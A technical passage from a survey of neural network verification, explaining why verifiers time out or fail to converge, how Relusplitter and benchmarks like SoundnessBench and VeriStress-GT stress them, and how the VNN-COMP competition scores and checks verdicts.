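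### The same instance with different methods

A small change to the earlier example creates an instance that is impossible for one method and trivial for another. Let the network have d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let the margin be

μ(x) = γ + Σᵢ [σ(xᵢ + 1) − σ(xᵢ) − 1].

Every bracket is zero, so the margin is γ everywhere. Suppose the verifier uses interval arithmetic and splits the input set into boxes. If xᵢ lies between a and a + w, the smallest value of σ(xᵢ + 1) is a + 1 and the largest value of σ(xᵢ) is a + w, so the lower bound on the bracket is −w. For a box with all sides of width w, the lower bound on the margin is γ − d·w.

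With d = 10 and γ = 0.1, this is positive only if w is less than 0.01. The verifier then needs more than 100 intervals per coordinate, or more than 10²⁰ boxes. At a billion boxes per second, this would take over 3,000 years. Using boxes with unequal sides wouldn't avoid this, because the interval bound is positive only if a box's ten widths add up to less than 0.1, and any such box has a smaller volume than a cube with sides of 0.01.

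A linear bound proves the property without splitting, because each xᵢ cancels. Splitting on ReLUs would also prove it, because all 20 neurons are stable, which leaves only one activation pattern. Combinatorial difficulty therefore depends on both the instance and the method.

The input set can also generate the cases. A property might let an attacker change any five pixels of a 28-by-28 image to any values. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FOCUSBRANCH* that there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose the pixels. Their verifier, FocusBranch, can fix one changed pixel and bound the margin for every choice of the other four at once, and a positive bound settles about 15 billion choices. If the bound is negative, the verifier fixes a second pixel and tries again. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks and the strongest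 earlier tool verified 42.5%, a difference that the number of pixel choices can't explain because it was the same for both tools.

The choice of what to split on also affects how many instances a verifier solves. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) covers properties that compare several runs of a network. Its splitting rule solved 33 instances in a traffic-sign set, while two rules that split individual neurons solved 23 and 24 and produced more subproblems. However, the paper's rule gives up completeness.

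Changing the order in which a verifier visits its subproblems has a more limited effect. Zhang and colleagues start with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample, which made verification up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10 networks. The gains are largest for violated properties, because one counterexample ends the search. If the property is true, the verifier has to settle every branch in any order. Ren and colleagues also shorten the search when the property is true, by fixing several neurons at once and skipping the subproblems in between. This cut the average time by 17% to 30%, a small gain compared with the effect of a better bound.

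### Making a network harder without changing its function

Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify while leaving the function it computes unchanged. It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. One identity that makes this possible holds for any numbers z and t:

z = t + σ(z − t) − σ(t − z).

A neuron that is always active returns its input z. If t lies strictly within the range of z, the right-hand side gives the same output but uses two unstable ReLUs. In the original small network, for example, one can replace σ(x + 1) with

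3/2 + σ(x − 1/2) − σ(1/2 − x),

which also equals x + 1. The margin is still γ, but the best bound from a linear relaxation falls from γ to γ − 1/4, because the relaxation treats the two new ReLUs separately. A single split at x = 1/2 recovers the exact bound.

Making the same replacement for every input of the ten-input network lowers the first bound from 0.1 to −2.4. Each split on a new input raises the bound by 1/4. Since γ is less than 1/4, the verifier can't prove any subproblem until it has split on all ten inputs, which produces 1,024 subproblems, or 2,047 including those it split along the way. With 30 inputs, the total is more than two billion. The same relaxation proved the original network's property without splitting.

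The two networks are identical only in real arithmetic, since they can round differently.

The 2026 competition included 120 Relusplitter instances, based on aircraft and image networks from earlier years. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came second overall, solved all of them. SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties, but like six other tools it found all 24 violations. This is expected because a search for counterexamples only has to run the network, and Relusplitter doesn't change the network's outputs. The scores don't measure how much harder Relusplitter made the instances, because the totals combine original and modified networks, and the tools had three times as long on the modified ones.

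### Timeouts on current image classifiers

Verifiers also time out on networks that weren't designed to be difficult. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method for making networks provably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results, where "certified" is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proved robust.

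| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

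Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out, or about 5%. Those tasks alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, so network size alone doesn't explain the timeouts. Widening may have had no effect at 8/255 because training for the larger radius leaves fewer unstable neurons in both networks, but the figures don't include the number of unstable neurons.

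The timeouts also make it hard to compare the networks. At 2/255 the wide one seems less robust, with 60.28% certified against 66.04%. If every image that timed out were robust, the figures would be 74.61% and 72.62%, and the order would reverse. The difference in certified percentages may therefore be due more to the verifier than to the networks.

Kaulen's table doesn't separate the timeouts by cause, which would require a record of each search.

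### What the search log can show

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a queue of open subproblems. When it proves a subproblem, the queue shrinks by one. When the bound is negative and the verifier has to split the subproblem, two new ones replace it, so the queue grows by one. If the verifier proves a fraction p of the subproblems it examines, the queue length changes by 1 − 2p per subproblem on average, so the queue grows as long as the verifier proves fewer than half of them.

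In the log of a combinatorially difficult search, each subproblem takes a short and fairly constant time, but the number of open subproblems keeps rising until the verifier runs out of time or memory. By contrast, when a network is so large that computing a single bound takes minutes, the verifier reaches its limit after examining only a few subproblems.

Loose bounds can produce the same log as a search with too many cases. Suppose a verifier applies interval arithmetic to the ten-input network, before Relusplitter modifies it, and repeatedly halves the widest side of each box. It gets its first positive bound only after 68 halvings. Until then it proves nothing, so the log shows the queue doubling at every level, even though the network has only one activation pattern and each bound takes almost no time to compute.

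The bounds in such a log also look normal, because they rise with every split, starting from −9.9, as they usually do in successful searches. In the trees that Ren and colleagues recorded, the bound never fell along 72% to 99% of the paths, depending on the network. It fell on the others because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for its relaxation at each subproblem and sometimes gets a worse bound. The next section examines how fast the bounds rise, which is more informative than whether they rise.

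A more direct test is to run the instance again with a tighter relaxation and compare the number of subproblems. Running time is a poor guide because tighter relaxations usually take longer to compute. On the ten-input network, replacing interval arithmetic with linear bounds reduces the count from more than 10²⁰ to 1, so the loose bound was the cause. If a much tighter relaxation removes only a few subproblems, any method that splits in the same way probably does have to settle that many cases.

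## Convergence difficulty

A verifier can also fail because its lower bound on the margin rises too slowly or stops rising while still below zero. People use "failure to converge" for three problems. In an unfinished optimization, the verifier stops before it finds the best bound its relaxation allows. With a loose relaxation, even that best bound is below zero. In slow refinement, the bound keeps rising as the verifier splits the input set, but reaches the true margin only in the limit.

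### Unfinished optimization

The modified small network from the previous section, in which two unstable ReLUs replace σ(x + 1), has a bound that an optimizer can improve. Write z for x − 1/2, which lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The margin is

μ = γ − z + σ(z) − σ(−z),

which still equals γ everywhere because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. The relaxation puts the line αz below σ(z) and the line 1/4 − z/2 above σ(−z), so the margin is at least γ − 1/4 + (α − 1/2)z. The worst z gives the bound

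γ − 1/4 − |α − 1/2|/2.

α-CROWN, the bounding method from *Fast and Complete*, adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving each one a little in the direction that raises the bound. With γ = 0.3, the bound is −0.2 at α = 1, −0.05 at α = 0.7 and 0.05 at α = 0.5, where it proves the property. If the verifier stops at α = 0.7, it proves nothing, but −0.05 is still a correct lower bound because αz lies below σ(z) for every α between 0 and 1.

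β-CROWN adds a second set of parameters for use after a split. Suppose the verifier splits on σ(z) and takes the half where z ≥ 0. There σ(z) equals z, so the margin is at least γ − 1/4 + z/2. Minimizing this over the original range of z gives γ − 1/2, which is worse than the best bound before the split, because the calculation ignores the condition z ≥ 0. β-CROWN therefore subtracts βz, with β ≥ 0. Since βz isn't negative on this half, subtracting it can't raise the expression there. The bound becomes γ − 1/4 − |β − 1/2|/2, and gradient ascent on β brings it back up to γ − 1/4. Splitting on the other ReLU as well raises it to γ.

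The same reasoning covers any number of split conditions, each with its own multiplier. As with the linear programs described earlier, any nonnegative multipliers (a feasible dual point) give a valid lower bound, so the verifier doesn't need to find the best ones. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the method is sound whether or not the optimizer converges. This holds in exact arithmetic, and the earlier section on rounding explains how to keep dual bounds valid in floating point.

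Stopping early is often the better choice. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with published results for a verifier that solves a linear program for every subproblem. Both used the same splitting rule on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per property. The linear-programming verifier averaged about 1,000 subproblems and 2,368 seconds per property and timed out on 36%. β-CROWN averaged about 510,000 subproblems and 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. Some of this gain comes from running on a graphics processor.

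If a minimization over the inputs stops early, the value it has found is only an upper bound on the minimum. Suppose the margin is x − 0.1 for x between 0 and 1, and a search that starts at x = 1 stops at x = 0.4. It has found a margin of 0.3, but the minimum is −0.1. A tool that treated 0.3 as a lower bound would report a false proof. A mixed-integer solver that runs out of time typically reports both the best value it has found and a lower bound on all possible values, and only the lower bound can prove a property.

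### Relaxations that are too loose

No slope gives a bound above γ − 1/4 on the modified network, so with γ = 0.1 the optimizer levels off at −0.15 however long it runs.

The cause is the triangle relaxation. For an unstable neuron y = σ(z), with z between l and u, it keeps the usual upper line through (l, 0) and (u, u) and requires both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. These three lines enclose the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation of this one function can be tighter. α-CROWN uses only one lower line at a time, but choosing the best slope compensates for this. Wang and colleagues prove that, with l and u fixed, the best α and β give exactly the optimum of the linear program built from these triangles. β-CROWN can also improve l and u during the optimization and so give a tighter bound than that linear program. But the optimization is then no longer concave, and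 gradient ascent may converge to a value that isn't the best.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers that relax each neuron separately, whether they solve the original problem or its dual. Computing the optimal bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks took more than 22 years of processor time. These bounds certified images within a radius only slightly larger than that of an existing method that needs much less computation. Attacks, which give an upper limit on the true radius, succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large. A stronger attack might have narrowed that gap, but better relaxations of single neurons evidently could not close it.

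A verifier can pass this barrier by adding constraints that link several neurons. Let y₁ stand for σ(z) and y₂ for σ(−z) in the modified network. At z = 0, the triangles allow y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1/4, although the true outputs are both 0. The constraint y₁ − y₂ = z rules this out and raises the bound to γ without any splitting. Such a constraint, called a cutting plane, removes impossible values while keeping every real behaviour of the network. Ladner and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, among the components of α,β-CROWN. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents another approach, which still relaxes one neuron at a time, but as a function of all its inputs instead of their weighted sum.

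Splitting also overcomes the barrier, since a ReLU whose input has a fixed sign needs no relaxation. Wang and colleagues compared the approaches on 1,000 images per network. The table shows the percentage of images verified, and the last column gives an upper limit obtained from attacks. PRIMA is a verifier that uses multi-neuron constraints.

| Network | Linear bounds | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting | Upper limit |
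|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

The linear bounds in the first column use fixed slopes, so part of their shortfall comes from unfinished optimization rather than the barrier. On the first network, a mixed-integer solver also tightened some of the neuron bounds β-CROWN used. Even so, most of the images that linear bounds failed to verify on the small convolutional network were robust.

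Multi-neuron constraints take a lot of computing time, which recent methods are meant to limit. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) selects neurons with the rules normally used to decide which ones to split, but computes joint bounds for them instead of splitting them. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens neuron bounds and shrinks the input region by reusing linear constraints that the verifier has already produced.

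The shape of the input set can also cause a large loss. If the Euclidean length of a change to an image is limited, the allowed inputs form a ball. A box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this geometric loss and distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from poor linear bounds over the enclosing set. An earlier method enclosed the values entering each layer in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, which fits badly once the weights have rotated and stretched the set. Their method keeps the rotated shape and optimizes the linear bounds for it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the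 best existing methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound.

Multi-neuron constraints can also fail to give exact bounds. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A relaxation that works one layer at a time therefore can't give a bound above 0, no matter how many neurons it treats jointly. The same problem affects relaxations that span any fixed number of layers, and in other networks the error can be arbitrarily large.

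Mao and colleagues also show that such relaxations become exact if the verifier splits the input set into suitable convex pieces or adds certain ReLUs that leave the function unchanged.

### Refinement that needs too many steps

On the original small network, interval arithmetic gives a bound of γ − w on a box of width w. With n equal boxes the bound is γ − 1/n, so the proof needs more than 1/γ boxes. That is 11 boxes for γ = 0.1 and 1,048,577 for γ = 2⁻²⁰. The network has one input and one activation pattern in both cases, so the number of boxes depends only on the margin γ.

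With γ = 0, the weaker property μ ≥ 0 is true, but the bound is −1/n for every n, so no finite splitting of this kind proves it. No counterexample exists either, so the verifier continues until it reaches its time limit or a minimum box size. The minimum size can also stop the verifier before it reaches a possible proof. If the verifier halves boxes and stops once their width is below 10⁻⁶, the limit that JET uses, interval arithmetic leaves γ = 2⁻²⁰ undecided because the last bound is exactly zero.

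Refinement can be slow even when few subproblems are open. Suppose a verifier applies linear bounds to the modified network and cuts each unproved box into thirds. The two outer boxes don't contain x = 1/2, where the ReLUs change sign, so their bounds are exact and the verifier proves them at once. The best bound on the middle box, of width w, is γ − w/4. With γ = 2⁻²⁰, the proof takes 12 rounds and ends with 25 boxes. With γ = 0, the search for a proof of μ ≥ 0 never ends, even though at most three boxes are open at any time. Cutting the range at x = 1/2 would finish the proof in one step.

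The verifier in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) avoids endless searches by weakening its guarantee. It checks the strict property μ > 0, which is false if the smallest margin is exactly zero, even at a single input. But a numerical search may find only nearby inputs with margins such as 10⁻⁹, and the bounds never become positive. The verifier therefore searches each box for an input with a small margin and returns it if the margin is at most δ, a small positive number chosen by the user. Otherwise, it computes a bound and splits the box if the bound isn't positive. If the bounds tighten in proportion to the size of the box, they eventually come within δ of the margins that the search found, and the process ends.

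A verifier is δ-complete if it either proves the property or returns such a point, called a δ-counterexample. With δ = 0.01, 100 equal boxes are always enough on the small network. The verifier proves the property for any γ above 0.01 and returns an input for any smaller γ, even γ = 2⁻²⁰, where the property is true. A "proved" verdict means the same as before, but the method can no longer settle properties whose smallest margin lies between 0 and δ. Running the network on the returned input may reveal a genuine violation, but if the margin there is between 0 and δ, the question remains open. A smaller δ leaves fewer properties unsettled but requires more boxes.

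### Controllers in closed loop

A neural network controller reads the state of a physical system, such as a spacecraft's position and velocity, and returns a command. The system responds, and the network reads the new state. To check such a loop, a verifier encloses every state the system could reach after one step in a simple shape, then uses that shape as the starting set for the next step. The shape usually includes some states the system can't reach, and this excess can grow in later steps.

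Suppose the state is one number x, the controller returns −x/2, and the next state is x plus the command. The state halves at every step, so a range of width 1 shrinks to a width of about 10⁻¹² after 40 steps. Interval arithmetic treats x and −x/2 as independent, so each step multiplies the computed width by 1.5, and after 40 steps it is about 11 million.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a competition for verifiers of such systems. In one of the competition's 12 problems, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below 0.2 + 0.002054·r for 40 seconds, where r is the distance between them. The controller acts once a second. The simulated paths looked stable, but the set of states that the tool CORA computed grew so fast that CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds.

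Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit for this problem remaining unsolved. The limit doesn't explain why CORA's sets grew, because it defines which states are allowed and normally doesn't affect the calculation of the reachable ones. The margin between the speed and the limit is also very small from the start. At the closest allowed starting position and the highest starting speed, the limit is about 0.403 and the speed 0.396. Another tool, JuliaReach, proved the property after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. This narrowed the starting set but also raised the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205, so either change could explain the success.

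Splitting the starting set helped with several other problems. The table shows the results of three tools and, where the report gives it, the number of pieces the set was split into.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 1,024 pieces, 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown, 6 s | Proved, 225 pieces, 67 s | Proved, 72 pieces, 825 s |
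| Navigation, standard controller | Proved by repeated splitting, 412 s | Proved, 640 pieces, 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 25 pieces, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |

How well an enclosure works depends on the system, and no tool is best on every one. JuliaReach did prove the quadrotor property for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each direction. The controller also matters. The two navigation controllers perform the same task, but the designers trained one on sets of states instead of single states, and its reachable sets are much easier to enclose.

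Frequent control steps may add to the difficulty. In one problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest this is one reason most tools failed. CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

### Tests for the three problems

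Running the optimizer for longer on one subproblem that the verifier couldn't prove, without splitting it, tests whether the optimization was unfinished. If the bound rises above zero, the verifier had stopped too early. If it levels off below zero, the relaxation is probably too loose, although the optimizer may also be stuck. Solving the linear program for the same subproblem, with the same neuron bounds, can distinguish the two. If the linear program gives a clearly higher bound, the optimizer was stuck. If a cutting plane or a single split raises the bound when more iterations didn't, the relaxation was too loose.

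To test for slow refinement, shrink the box around the place where the bound is lowest and record the bound at each width. When the error is proportional to the width, the bound has the form b(w) = m − c·w, and two measurements give its limit:

m = 2·b(w/2) − b(w).

On the original small network with γ = 0.1, interval arithmetic gives −0.4 at w = 1/2 and −0.15 at w = 1/4, so m = −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, which is the true margin. If m is positive, splitting will work near that point once the width falls below m/c. If m is zero, splitting in this way may never finish. If m is negative, the property is probably false, and the verifier should look for a counterexample there. A third measurement shows whether the error is proportional to the width. When m is no larger than the rounding error in the bounds, the estimate is meaningless and the measurements need repeating in higher precision.

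For a controller, one can compare the width of the computed set with the spread of many simulated paths at each step. If the computed set widens while the paths draw together, as in the example with 40 steps, the enclosure is the likely cause of the widening. If the paths spread at a similar rate, the system itself amplifies small differences, and even an exact enclosure would widen.

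## Competitions and test problems with known answers

A timeout is an obvious failure, but a false "proved" looks the same as a correct one. Exposing the error takes an input that violates the property, and such inputs can be hard to find, which is why testing alone is not enough. A false "violated" is easier to catch, because the tool should supply a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once.

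For most test problems nobody knows the right answer, so researchers compare verifiers with one another. Troxell and colleagues point out that the verification competition treats a property as true if no tool finds a valid counterexample. A mistake that every tool makes then counts as a correct result, and so does a lucky guess.

### Scoring without an answer key

Under the 2026 rules set out by Ladner and colleagues, a correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout, error or "unknown" earns none. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the same counterexample rule for the previous year, but Troxell and colleagues say that the competition used a majority vote when the disagreement came from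 numerical tolerances.

The large penalty discourages guessing only if someone can catch a wrong guess. Suppose a tool has reached no conclusion and answers "proved" anyway. Let f be the probability that the property is false, and q the probability that some tool then finds a counterexample. The expected score is

10 − 160·f·q.

If every false proof is caught (q = 1), guessing raises the expected score only when the property is more than 93.75% likely to be true. Guessing helps even at 50% if attacks expose only one false proof in ten.

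SobolBox, whose "proofs" rest on samples, received credit for 204 of them in the competition's main track and only two penalties. Both penalties came on cGAN, a set of 21 instances about image generators, where it also received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. The extra result may well be correct, but without a counterexample the organisers would have accepted it even if it were wrong.

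Some problem sets can hardly expose false proofs. One set, on vision transformers, excludes the instances for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and its designers acknowledge that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers. For the CIFAR-100 set, they deliberately kept about 18% of instances with known counterexamples.

The table gives the outcomes for the main track's 3,373 instances. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others, so it combines timeouts, errors and "unknown" results with instances the tool never attempted.

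| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,382 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | 1,596 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | 1,325 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | 1,696 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |
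| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | 1,805 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 1,937 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | 2,812 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 2,164 |

The penalties also have mixed causes, because they include violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file. This fits the results on the aircraft networks, where other tools found 47 violations and Agate received 46 penalties. Agate probably found real counterexamples there and recorded them wrongly. But on cGAN, Agate received penalties on 18 of the 21 instances, and α,β-CROWN proved the property in eight of the 21, so at least five of the penalties were for properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. If those proofs are right, those properties had no counterexamples, so Agate must have had another fault as well.

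The final score also doesn't show how often a tool was wrong. The organisers scale the scores on each set of problems so that the best tool gets 100, and they count a negative total as zero. Once a tool's total on a set reaches zero, further errors don't lower its score. Agate finished the aircraft set with −6,050 points and a score of 0. NeuralSAT came fourth despite 94 penalties, which amount to 14,100 points before scaling. But on a set of only 12 instances, a single penalty cancelled all of nnenum's credit.

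Vibecheck came second without a penalty, although its developers wrote it in about two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. The lack of a penalty is good evidence against bugs that other tools' counterexamples can expose, but much weaker evidence against false proofs on instances where nobody finds a counterexample.

### Checking counterexamples

Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by up to a fixed tolerance. The tolerance was meant to allow for rounding error, but it also changed the problem being solved. For the small network with γ = 10⁻⁵, the property is true, so a tool that proves it is right. But every input has a margin of 10⁻⁵, so with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, any input would pass as a counterexample. The competition could then count two contradictory answers as correct. A tolerance on the inputs causes the same trouble, since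 a property may hold throughout the specified set and fail just outside it.

For 2026 the organisers made the check stricter, and the input must now satisfy the specification exactly. As in 2025, they ignore any outputs the tool reports. They recompute the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If these outputs meet the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "proved" verdict. If they miss those conditions by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns 10 points, but its counterexample can't be used against another tool.

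On the small network with γ = 10⁻⁵, both answers therefore still earn full points, but the near miss no longer counts against the tool that was right. The tolerance is also absolute, so it is looser for networks with small outputs. If all of a network's scores were below 0.00005 in magnitude, every input in the set would earn points as a counterexample.

Recomputing the outputs can also cause a correct proof to be rejected. With γ = 10⁻⁸, a program that adds the terms from left to right in single precision returns a margin of 0 at x = 0, as an earlier section showed. If the violation condition is μ(x) ≤ 0 and ONNX Runtime adds in that order, x = 0 is a valid counterexample, and a tool that proved the property for the real-number network loses 150 points. Ladner and colleagues accept that verdicts this close to the boundary depend on the implementation. Using the same software each time gives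 a competition the repeatable outcomes it needs, but those outcomes can still be wrong for the real-number network.

### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench includes instances with planted counterexamples, so it doesn't rely on other tools to find the violations. The counterexamples are designed to be hard to find with standard attacks, which start from some input and repeatedly move it in the direction that lowers the margin. If a verifier reports "proved" on such an instance, running the network at the planted input refutes it. The known answer is very reliable because checking it takes one run of the network and no verifier. If the margin at that input is well below zero, rounding in the check can't explain the contradiction.

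The clearest finding so far, described in the section on nondeterminism, is that one configuration of α,β-CROWN claimed to prove every instance with a hidden counterexample. A comparison between tools could easily have missed this, because the competition's rules would have counted all of those proofs as correct if the other tools had timed out.

The α,β-CROWN team submitted a version of SoundnessBench to the 2026 competition, with 60 instances on two fairly simple networks. Under the competition's rules, a tool loses points for a false proof only if some tool finds the counterexample, which the designers deliberately made hard to find. The competition may therefore reward the errors that the set is meant to expose. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth. That would also help with SAT ReLU, the set built from logical formulas.

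A planted counterexample can help locate an error as well as detect it. One can run the network on that input, record the value of every neuron, and compare each value with the bounds the verifier computed for a region containing the input. The earliest neuron whose value falls outside its bounds is close to where the error arose. A discrepancy in the last digit suggests rounding, while a large one suggests a bug. The verifier ACT includes a similar check on sampled inputs, which doesn't require a known answer but may miss the input that exposes the error.

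### Instances that are robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues built VeriStress-GT to test whether a verifier fails to prove true properties, which problems with hidden counterexamples can't test. The program has nine methods for generating networks that are robust by construction. One produces the paired-bias networks described at the start. Another, called mutually exclusive activation patterns (MEAP), is designed to defeat relaxations that treat neurons separately.

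A MEAP network arranges its neurons in pairs. For an image x₀, a direction w and a positive constant γ, the inputs to the two neurons in a pair are

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀).

Each pair has its own direction, but its z₁ and z₂ always add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The pair's value, r = max(σ(z₁), σ(z₂)), is therefore also at least γ. The score of the correct class is the smallest r over all pairs, and every rival's score is 0, so the margin is at least γ on every possible input.

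With one input between −1 and 1, x₀ = 0, w = 1 and γ = 0.1, the pair's value is 0.1 + |x|, whose minimum is 0.1. Each neuron's input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable, and interval arithmetic allows both outputs to be 0 at once. That gives a bound of 0, just short of a proof. The loss grows when the network combines several pairs, because it has to build maxima and minima out of ReLUs:

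max(a, b) = b + σ(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − σ(a − b).

Interval arithmetic treats the two terms in each formula as independent, so the upper bound on r becomes 2.2 instead of 1.1. If the network then takes the minima one after another, each additional pair lowers the bound on the margin by 2.2. With 128 pairs, the largest number in the experiments, the bound is −279.4, while the true minimum is still 0.1.

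Troxell and colleagues generated 225 instances whose properties are all supposed to be true. They ran five verifiers on them, mostly with a time limit of 600 seconds. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved.

| Method (instances) | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP (14) | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Exact radius (31) | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
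| Input corners (22) | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Paired biases (46) | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant on the input set (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Contracting layers (50) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention, dominant key (18) | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention, fixed order (17) | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Polynomial (22) | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

No verifier was best at everything. PyRAT proved all the MEAP instances, in 21 seconds on average. NeuralSAT did best near the exact radius but proved fewer than half of the MEAP instances. More than a fifth of the set has contracting layers, each of which shrinks any change to its input, and these instances were easy for every tool. The five "constant" instances show again that size alone doesn't make a network hard to verify. Their first layers map the whole input set to a single point. Up to 50 more layers follow, but the four tools that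 solved these instances took only 4 to 6 seconds on average.

Many of the zeros were not caused by difficulty. Marabou's 57 failures on the attention and polynomial networks were all errors or unsupported operations. Such labels can be unreliable. The detailed results list PyRAT's 22 failures on the polynomial networks as timeouts, but the totals add up only if the summary counts them as errors. The number of proofs by nnenum also differs between the two sets of results, at 105 in one and 102 in the other.

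Across all these runs, Marabou falsely reported a violation five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. Troxell and colleagues attribute the false reports at 0.999 times the exact radius to numerical tolerances.

Every correct answer here is "proved", so a tool that always returned "proved" would get a perfect score. The bug in the handling of "or" therefore showed up only on the instances just outside the exact radius. A network with five classes is not robust if rival 1, 2, 3 or 4 can overtake the correct class. The faulty routine checked the rivals in turn but returned only the last result, so if rival 1 could win but rival 4 couldn't, it reported that the network was robust. The corrected version returns "violated" as soon as it finds a rival that can win, and "proved" only after ruling out all of them.

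The order of the rivals doesn't matter mathematically, so changing it is an easy test for this kind of bug. Moving rival 1 to the end would have produced the correct answer instead of the false proof. A small rounding error would be unlikely to depend on the order when the verifier handles each rival separately.

### Whether the known answers are right

A test problem with a wrong label would make a correct verifier look faulty. Some labels in VeriStress-GT are more reliable than others, although the paper describes all of them as proven analytically.

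The exact-radius instances are the most doubtful, because a mixed-integer solver computes the radius. For each rival class, the solver finds the smallest change to the image that makes the rival's score equal the original class's score, and the smallest of these changes is the radius r. The instances use an ε between 0.5 and 0.9999 times r. The encoding is exact, but the appendix doesn't give the solver or its tolerances. If r is 0.01, the gap between r and the largest ε is 10⁻⁶, the same as a common solver tolerance.

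Whether an error matters depends on its direction. A tolerance that admits near misses makes the solver find a change that is slightly too small. This understates r, so ε is smaller than intended and the label "robust" remains correct. But a solver can also overstate r by missing a solution or stopping early. Many solvers stop by default when their best solution is within 0.01% of the proven bound, which equals the slack left at 0.9999. If r came from the best solution instead of the bound, some labels at that setting could be wrong.

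If the solver understated r, an instance just outside the radius might be robust despite its "not robust" label. This label is easy to check because the solver also returns the change to the image, and exact arithmetic can confirm that the change makes the rival class score at least as high as the correct one.

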